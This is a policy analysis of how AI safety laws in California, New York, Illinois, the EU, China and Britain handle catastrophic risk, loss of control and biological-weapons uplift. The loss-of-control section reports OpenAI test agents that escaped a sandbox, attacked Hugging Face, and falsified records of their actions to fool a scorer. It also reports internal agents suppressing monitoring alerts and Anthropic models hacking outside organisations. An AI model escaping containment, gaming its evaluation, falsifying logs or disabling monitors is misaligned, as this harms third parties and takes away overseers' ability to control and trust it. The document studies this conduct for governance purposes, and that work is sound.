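Harms similar to those in the hypothetical bookkeeping agent example already exist. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for international escalation on ten documented incidents. In one, thousands of unconnected users used the image generator in xAI's chatbot Grok to make nonconsensual sexual images of people, some of them minors, at up to about 6,700 images an hour. In another, OpenAI disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The researchers judged that both cases deserved an international response, even though no single image or conversation would be reported to a national authority as a catastrophe.

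Neither would be a catastrophic risk under the state laws, because each consists of many separate events and neither involves a weapon, a listed crime committed by an unsupervised model, or a model that has evaded control. The definition would not cover even 80 suicides that followed conversations with the same chatbot.

There is a reasonable case for this limit. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year in separate crashes, and the states regulate them through licences, product standards and lawsuits, without any law on catastrophes. If the definition covered every harm that adds up across millions of users, almost any popular product could meet it, and an emergency office could receive more reports about ordinary faults than it can handle. Consumer protection or child safety laws, for instance, may suit the chatbot better.

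That argument is weaker for cases like the bookkeeping agent, where one flaw causes all the losses and the developer could stop them with one fix. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping smaller incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period. The shared cause could be technical, such as the same model, but it could also be a similar behaviour that emerges in several models or a common adversary. Financial regulators already look for such patterns. A state could apply the idea to a single developer's model by defining "single incident" to include repeated harm from the same flaw.

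Patterns across companies are harder to detect because no developer can see its competitors' incidents. Some harms, such as the condition measured in the ChatGPT figures, also have no starting point and persist from week to week, so a regulator would need to know the normal level before it could spot a rise. At present, only developers have the data to work out that level. The trial was small, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some of the ten incidents differently. But the gap they describe can be seen in the text of the statutes without relying on the trial.

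### No safety standard for release

None of the three states sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release. For example, a developer might find that its new model can give expert help with a biological weapon. It describes the result accurately in its report, says it thinks its safeguards are good enough, and publishes the report as the model goes on sale. If its framework allows this, the developer has complied with California's law. The public, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may all learn of the result the day the model goes on sale.

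A developer may also redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full version for five years, which would help in a later investigation. SB 53 gives officials no general right to inspect a company or test its models, so for now California relies much more on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues say the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure officials get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

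The duty to follow one's own framework could have some force, because the attorney general can sue a company that promises not to release a model with a certain capability and then releases one. However, the duty favours companies that make vague promises over those that make precise ones, so much of the law's value will depend on how much detail California demands. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices the state still has to make.

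Nobody outside the government can yet judge how these laws are working, because the first anonymised summaries of incidents are not due until January 2027, when California's emergency office must start producing them. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's is due by January 2029.

### Attempts in Washington to override the states

Congress could override these state laws, because federal law prevails where the two conflict. SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt in Congress to override state laws also failed.

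In December 2025, President Trump instead issued an order threatening states that have AI laws with Justice Department lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Such an order cannot repeal a state law. The department would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid, and the state could enforce it until then. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks of the order, and Illinois passed its act the following year.

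The main federal proposal of 2026 is a draft Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's frontier provisions closely follow the three state laws, although it would also override some state regulation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have passed any of these measures.

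The state laws on frontier AI share nearly all their definitions, and a company that reports within 72 hours and pays for an audit will satisfy the strictest version of each rule. Opponents of state regulation usually complain about a patchwork of conflicting rules, but that complaint is weak for these laws. It has some basis for state AI laws in general, since the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counted 276 laws connected with AI, from research budgets to bans on AI-generated child abuse images. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the frontier laws' common approach as a national standard in practice and calls this "reverse federalism".

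The effect of a federal override on catastrophic risks depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal statute with the same duties would extend them to the whole country. A ban on state regulation without a replacement would leave only voluntary federal reviews and the occasional export letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that Congress should override the frontier laws only if the federal law meets minimum conditions. One condition is that the government provides independent checks on developers until a reliable market for private checks exists. Illinois has required audits without waiting for such a market, so its first auditors may have little experience.

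### How California, New York and Illinois rate on the coverage scale

| Risk | California, now | New York and Illinois, once their laws take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift | Binding duty on the developer | Binding duty on the developer |
| Loss of control | Binding duty on the developer | Binding duty on the developer |
| Offensive cyber capability | Binding duty on the developer, but only for attacks without meaningful human oversight | The same |
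| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named |

The three states name the first three risks more plainly than the EU's AI Act, which lists them only in its preamble. They still get a lower grade than the EU because their statutes don't empower any authority to suspend training or withdraw a model. An attorney general might use other state laws to seek a court order against a developer that broke its own framework, but a court would have no grounds to act against a developer that followed a weak one.

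The provisions that earn Illinois its grade take effect in stages. Incident reporting begins in 2027, but developers don't have to have a safety framework, in which they commit to testing for these dangers, until 2028.

Laws written for catastrophic AI risk do not cover concentration of power because a small group could use AI to take control of a company or a government without killing 50 people or destroying any property. If the group used obedient models, the models would not have evaded their developer's control either.

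## Who must prevent a loss of control over AI?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's computers, although nobody had told them to. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, for example by running programs or sending messages. OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible. Most AI laws tie their main duties to a model's release, so it is unclear how far they apply to such an attack.

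A developer can lose control of a model while training it, testing it or using it inside the company. Loss of control can also occur after release, when agents built on the model act in the outside world. The table shows which binding duties under AI law relate to loss of control at each stage. The California column covers the duties of large developers. New York and Illinois will add similar duties from 2027.

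| Stage | EU | California | US federal | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Notify the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold; other duties disputed | Publish and follow a safety framework | None | Ethics committee; expert review of some autonomous systems | None |
| Testing | Disputed | Report a few kinds of incident | None | As for training | None |
| Internal use | Disputed | Send the state summaries of risk assessments | None | As for training | None |
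| Release | Assess and reduce the risk; report serious incidents | Publish a report on the model | None, though an export letter can restrict foreign access | Security assessment of some public services | None |
| Action by agents | As for release | Report a few kinds of incident | None | As for release | None |

A model acquires its abilities and tendencies in training, but at that stage the laws mostly require documents. None expressly requires a developer to interrupt training when something looks wrong, although a California developer must do so if it has promised to in its own framework. OpenAI appears to have faced this choice. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff noticed abnormal communication between models in May but let training continue, and that the behaviour became fixed in the model. In China, an ethics committee could have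 objected, but the developer sets up that committee itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI measured how well its models could hack, it switched off the safety filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. About 700 of these agents got out of the environment and joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test scored them. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

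The attack lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down before OpenAI had linked it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

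METR's account is the best independent evidence of what the agents did. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The report did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies. It is therefore much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI ignored warnings, which later became a central question in court.

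### Who had to be told?

In July 2025, only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California joined them in January 2026, but a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that this incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

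KQED attributes this to the law's exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion is narrower than KQED implies. The only category that could apply is deception of the developer, and the law excludes only tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, thought the exclusion arguably did not apply. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

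Sixteen days after the hearing, METR supplied evidence on that point. Agents had worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in small parts of about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated. They were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read those records. A court might or might not treat that as deceiving OpenAI. The case for a duty to report is stronger than it looked in early August, but it still faces what Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest obstacle, which is that the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

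A developer often cannot know whether an incident shows such a risk until somebody has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires developers to know this before they report an incident, even though the report would help officials find out. They would require developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures even when nobody has been hurt.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He has a good case, because the bill's reportable incidents included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of a developer's controls. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so lawyers might have had much the same argument. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 in 2024. The company now wants California to strengthen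 SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

No federal or British AI law required a report. California's data-breach law does require companies to disclose some intrusions, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked. OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities.

### Does the AI Act reach an unreleased model?

Whether OpenAI had to report the incident in the EU depends partly on whether the AI Act covered the models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It adds that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, although Brando Benifei had complained that the EU learned of it from a blog post.

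The argument that the Act does not reach unreleased models rests on the Act's definitions. As the Huxiu commentary explains, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a company that never supplies a model is not its provider and has no duty under Article 55 to assess its risks or report incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also says these duties start when a model reaches the market.

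There are several arguments on the other side:

- Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use.
- The duty to notify the Commission can begin while the developer is still training the model.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, had been in limited release since 26 June. If it was available in the EU, at least one of the models was already on the market.
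- The Act exempts research and testing before release, but the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions.

The last of these is weaker than it sounds. MLex (2026) reported disagreement over how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check that a system meets the rules. OpenAI planned no such trial, so the escape does not fit the definition well, even though it had real effects.

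Anthropic's four incidents fit California's deception category even less well than OpenAI's incident does, because Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in them. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had hacked three other organisations during testing, and the company had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

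The Commission has acted as though it has authority over such cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the AI Office sent them requests for information because it judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. This does not settle the dispute, because both companies have other models on the European market and the office can question them about their safety practices whichever reading is right.

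The broader reading is persuasive for a model that its developer later releases, because the developer must then account for risks that arose during development. For a model that is never released, the definitions better support the narrower reading. If a court adopted the narrower reading, the EU's grade for loss of control over such models would fall from the highest on the coverage scale to "named in advice only".

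Even for models clearly on the market, reporting has been uneven. OpenAI filed a formal EU report after its agents took over a German wiki but not after the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has tried to make reporting easier by publishing a template and stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

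### Who could have ordered a stop?

Probably no official in any of these jurisdictions could have ordered OpenAI to end the test during those two and a half days. The AI Office could not enforce the Act until 2 August, and its main power is to restrict or withdraw models on the market. The US Commerce Department could have required a licence for foreigners to use the models, but that would not have stopped Americans from running the test. California's emergency office receives reports but cannot halt anything, and the state's attorney general would have needed a court order. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power over developers.

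A stronger government power to stop the test would have made little difference unless someone had discovered the problem earlier. OpenAI could have ended the test at any moment, but says it did not know what its agents were doing until Hugging Face told it. An official with full authority over OpenAI would have known even less. In fast incidents like this one, a duty to monitor tests continuously is more useful than a government's power to stop them, though that power could matter before a test begins or resumes.

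### Models that stay inside the company

Developers usually have their best models for some time before releasing them, and may run them internally with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. Regulators who wait for a model's release may therefore examine one that its developer has already replaced.

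In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If agents did this deceptively in ordinary work, it would fit California's deception category better than the July attack, because it would not have happened during a test. The state would still have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the behavior to the state, because California has not yet published its first summary of incidents.

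California is the only jurisdiction in the table whose law expressly requires a developer to tell officials about catastrophic risks from internal use. But the developer only has to send a summary of "any assessment" it has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule gives companies a reason to make fewer or shallower assessments if the law sets no minimum. California's safety frameworks reduce this problem somewhat, because a developer must describe in advance how it will assess internal use and then follow that description. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, the emergency office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them. This protects trade secrets but makes outside criticism nearly impossible.

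Developers can also restrain themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. No law required the pause, so OpenAI could decide for itself when the controls were strong enough.

Anthropic published a report saying that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. On 20 October, METR published a review of the relevant section, an unusual test of a company's self-assessment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

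METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic showed METR but withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because models lack the necessary abilities, a finding from July will become less reliable with each more capable model. Where a law depends on developers' own assessments, an official who received only a summary with the rating "low risk" would not know that the finding could soon be out of date.

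### AI that builds AI

The hardest case for laws triggered by a model's release is a model used mainly to build other models. A developer might train a model it never sells and use it to write the training code and select the data for a second model, which it does sell. If the first model has learned to evade monitoring, it could pass that tendency on to the second or tamper with its training in ways that staff do not notice.

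The EU's AI Act would probably reach the first model indirectly. When the second model goes on sale, its developer must assess the risks from developing it, including the first model's role. The Act's preamble also treats some internally used models as being on the market, but excludes those used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial product is arguably essential to providing it. A model that only runs experiments is a harder case. A model whose successors all stay inside the company could escape the Act entirely.

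California's law covers internal use directly, but only for models above its compute threshold. If a covered model is used to develop a training method that needs less compute, an equally capable successor could fall below that threshold. A fixed threshold therefore becomes less reliable as AI gets better at improving AI.

None of the laws in the table expressly limits the use of AI to build AI or requires a person to approve each new generation. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to prepare for fully automated AI research, which would also leave less time for correction. A quarterly summary is of limited use if a company can train several generations between summaries.

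### Agents as they act

After release, the developer may no longer control what a model does from day to day. A customer connects it to email, payments or industrial equipment, and the model chooses each action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) argues that current AI regimes cover data and models but not the agent as it acts. The paper distinguishes access control, which determines what data an agent may use, from action control, which determines what it may do with its tools when it acts. A company might properly let an agent read its customer files but still need a separate rule on whether the agent may delete them.

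The statutes only partly support this claim. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's high-risk rules will require logs, human oversight and a way to stop the system while it runs. These rules therefore cover what a system does, but only for listed uses and regulated products. Article 55 covers risks from a model's use, and the European Commission has confirmed that the rules apply to models used in agents. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes crimes that an unsupervised model commits. In China, some systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is at stake need expert review.

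The claim is more accurate for general-purpose agents outside those categories. Neither the AI Act nor California's law lists actions for which such an agent needs a person's approval. The developer must consider the danger in advance and may have to report harm later. In between, control depends on the limits that the developer and the customer have chosen. The AI Office has said that it is monitoring agents and will consider strategies for their risks if needed, but this does not amount to a rule.

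The German wiki incident shows how much can happen in that interval. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over the site, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also divided the work among themselves, so a rule that checked each action separately might have passed many steps that were harmless alone but formed part of an attack.

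### Do older laws already cover this?

Laws that aren't specific to AI may already cover some of this. Breaking into computers is a crime, careless companies can be liable for the damage they cause, and both rules apply whether or not a model has been released. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, it would probably have violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

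But criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, so the federal act is a poor fit for a carelessly run test. British law comes a little closer, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers reckless as well as intentional damage to computers. However, the accused must have known that the access or other act was unauthorised, and an engineer could not have known this without knowing that the agents had escaped.

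Negligence law fits better because it does not require intent. Hugging Face could argue that a careful company would not have run powerful hacking agents with their filters off in an environment they could leave. It chose to work with OpenAI on repairs and has not publicly sought damages, but the prospect of such claims gives developers a reason to take care beforehand. That incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the damages from a disaster that killed millions would far exceed any developer's assets. Victims must also prove what went wrong, usually from records that the developer holds.

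Security law can require the organisations it covers to protect their own systems. A hospital must keep out intruders, whether they are people or AI agents, but that duty does not require the developer to contain its agents. All of these laws let the developer decide whether to run a dangerous test, and officials usually become involved after something has gone wrong.

### California's suit against OpenAI

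On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53. They are the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares.

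The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

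The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Anthropic's incidents partly support the first point. They also weaken any argument that such behaviour was unforeseeable, at least for future tests.

The financial penalty could be small. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted only the 80 known losses of control, the total would be about $400,000, but it could also count misled customers, which would make the total much larger. The state also seeks restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

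The more important request is for a court order that would make OpenAI change how it develops and tests its models. SB 53 gives no California official the power to impose such changes directly. However, an order would bind only OpenAI, and the company could appeal. In the best-known comparable case, California cities and counties used public nuisance law to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes. They sued in 2000 and settled in 2019.

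## Who must prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons?

An AI model can help someone make a biological weapon while doing exactly what its user asks. A developer could therefore keep full control of its models and still leave this danger untouched. The help could come by three routes:

- A general-purpose model advises a novice, answering questions and correcting mistakes as a tutor would.
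- A specialised biological model, trained on data such as protein sequences, helps an expert design something new.
- Someone buys synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. AI may have supplied the sequence, but the sale turns it into material.

The table shows the main rules for each route in December 2026.

| Route | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
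| Advice from a general-purpose model | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the risk | No federal duty; California makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Security assessment for public chatbots; weapons uplift appears only in guidance |
| Design with a specialised model | Probably no duty under the AI Act | No duty on the developer | No clear duty on the developer |
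| Purchase of synthetic DNA | No EU-wide screening duty yet | Screening only for federally funded buyers, fully in force from October 2027 | Registration of some equipment and biological agents; no express duty to screen DNA orders |

### Weapons law, laboratory rules and AI law

Weapons law mostly punishes deliberate acts. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the United States, China and every EU country have joined, bans states from developing these weapons but has no inspectors. National laws extend the ban to individuals. In the United States, it is a crime to knowingly develop or acquire a biological agent for use as a weapon, or to knowingly help an organisation do so, but an AI developer normally doesn't know when its chatbot helps a stranger do this.

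Health and laboratory rules control dangerous material and experiments. American laboratories must register with the government before they keep certain pathogens and toxins. In the summer of 2026 the government announced a new policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who support tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would cause confusion. EU directives protect laboratory workers and set containment rules for genetically modified micro-organisms. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research. People usually break these rules by handling samples or running experiments, which a developer whose model produces only text or protein designs does not do.

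*Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes controls on DNA synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch. That leaves the AI model itself to AI law, which in most jurisdictions barely covers biology.

### Do models help novices?

How much law the first route needs depends on how much models help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

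The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use AI, namely the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the staff who judged the results did not know whose work they were judging.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant.

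That result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because AI could have made a substantial difference that the trial was too small to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

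There were also signs of a modest benefit:

- In the task of growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others. This just missed statistical significance, but the AI group also finished about six days sooner.
- The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A combined analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so it includes both a small hindrance and a large help.

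The participants' experience suggests why AI did not help more. Models often gave wrong sequences and materials for one of the core tasks, and novices did not always notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because someone learning to handle cells needs to see it done. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model.

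The trial has other limits. Participants got a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain anything, which spared them some of the hardest parts of a real attempt and makes the danger look larger than it is. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, which makes the danger look smaller, since a determined person would practise. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers founded, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board but, according to the researchers, no authority over the design.

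The trial also left out people who already have the skills. The Americans for Responsible Innovation briefing *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026) estimates that about 100,000 people can engineer a pandemic virus. That is an advocacy group's estimate, but even if the true number is a tenth of it, AI could matter more by helping some of these people than by training novices.

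### Newer models and company thresholds

The strongest models in the trial were well over a year old by December 2026. More recent evidence comes mainly from the companies themselves.

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

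These judgments do not contradict the trial. Anthropic was assessing later models, and a company choosing safeguards can treat a model as dangerous before it has proof. Outsiders can check the trial's design and repeat it, but they cannot fully do the same for a threshold decision, because Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the tests and decided how much to publish. However, Anthropic tested the models it was judging, while the trial cannot show what a model released in November 2026 can do.

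OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) found that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that scientists usually do with specialised models. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, though specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. The results show that the first two routes are beginning to merge. They are not evidence that a novice could make a weapon, because a protein that binds to its target may be the start of a medicine.

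The law still distinguishes between general-purpose models and specialised biological ones. OpenAI's models plainly count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act because they write text, but a specialised model that designs proteins equally well may not.

### ESM3, a protein model

ESM3 is a family of protein models that the company EvolutionaryScale introduced in 2024. A user gives the model partial information about a protein, such as a fragment of its sequence or a keyword for its function, and the model fills in the rest. Scientists can use it to look for new drugs or enzymes. Anyone may download the smallest version (1.4 billion parameters) for research. The larger versions (7 billion and 98 billion) run only on the company's servers, behind safety filters.

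Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that developers of models like ESM3 should have to assess and reduce the risk of misuse, as Article 55 of the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk. They concede that the Act probably does not cover ESM3 under the European Commission's current interpretation.

The main obstacle is the definition of a general-purpose model. The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not specify whether many tasks within one science are enough. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can either generate language or make images or video from text. ESM3 instead generates amino acid sequences. The guidelines also list models of weather or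 physical systems as examples outside the definition.

Training compute is the other obstacle. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the largest ESM3 model took about 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup>, roughly a tenth of that. California's threshold is about a hundred times ESM3's total. Lawmakers chose these thresholds with chatbots in mind, and chatbots need enormous amounts of compute because they are trained on many subjects. A model trained only on proteins can be among the best in its field with far less.

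Lawmakers could set a separate threshold for biology, as President Biden's 2023 order did. It required reports on most models only if their training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest ESM3 model would have exceeded this lower threshold about tenfold. No federal rule replaced it after President Trump rescinded the order.

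Qureshi and colleagues find some support for their position in the Act itself. Recital 98 in its preamble treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. An annex listing criteria for designating models with systemic risk gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. So the Commission could probably bring ESM3 under Article 55 without new legislation if it changed its view of what "general-purpose" means.

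The Commission's guidelines reasonably defend the definition by explaining that a model uses language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. The annex could also refer to a chatbot that happens to handle biological sequences.

Qureshi and colleagues appear to give the wrong training compute for the small downloadable model they focus on. Their figure, 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup>, seems to belong to the largest model. The usual rule of thumb, six times the parameters times the training tokens, gives about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 771 billion tokens, or about a fifteenth of the 10<sup>23</sup> in the guidelines. The small model therefore seems to fail the Commission's test on compute as well as on language. The largest model passes on compute but cannot be downloaded.

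### Would such a model make an attack more likely?

The legal dispute would matter little if biological models posed no real danger. In *The reality of AI and biorisk* (2025), Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues argued that current biological tools, though highly capable, were unlikely to increase the real-world risk. According to Qureshi and colleagues, they counted a tool as increasing the risk only if it would change the outcome by itself. A design is of no use to someone who cannot get the materials, make the agent and release it.

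Qureshi and colleagues reply that an attack is a chain of seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and that a model like ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small improvements at each step multiply, so if a tool raised the chance of success at each of the four from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of getting through all four would roughly double.

Both arguments can be right, because one concerns the relative change in probability and the other the final probability. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance still leaves a very small chance. The increase becomes alarming if many people try, or if the steps that AI does not affect become easier for other reasons. Nobody has measured the numbers that would decide between the two arguments. Qureshi and colleagues used their own judgement to rate each step from the model's documentation, and did not test whether the model helped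 anyone. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged that there were few robust models of biological risk to work from.

A ban or licence on biological models would also hinder their use in designing vaccines. A duty to test a model and restrict access where necessary would hinder this work less, and EvolutionaryScale already does something similar with its larger models. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), also treats the governance of biological data as a separate task. A government that restricted the most dangerous data would affect every model that needed it, large or small.

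### Models anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. It loses most of these powers when it publishes the weights, because others can run the model without the company's filters and train it further.

Participants in the novice trial had models without safety filters, so their results are closer to what someone could have done with a downloadable model of the same quality than to what an ordinary customer could have done with a public chatbot. When Anthropic decides that one of its models has reached a threshold, it can use safeguards to limit the danger from that model. But if a downloadable model later reaches the same level, nobody will be able to apply those safeguards to every copy.

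For general-purpose models, the EU's duties apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights. The developer's assessment before publication matters most, since a recall would come too late. California's rules also make no general exception for models with published weights. China's generative AI measures cover services offered to the public, so it is less clear what they require of a company that only publishes weights and leaves others to run the model.

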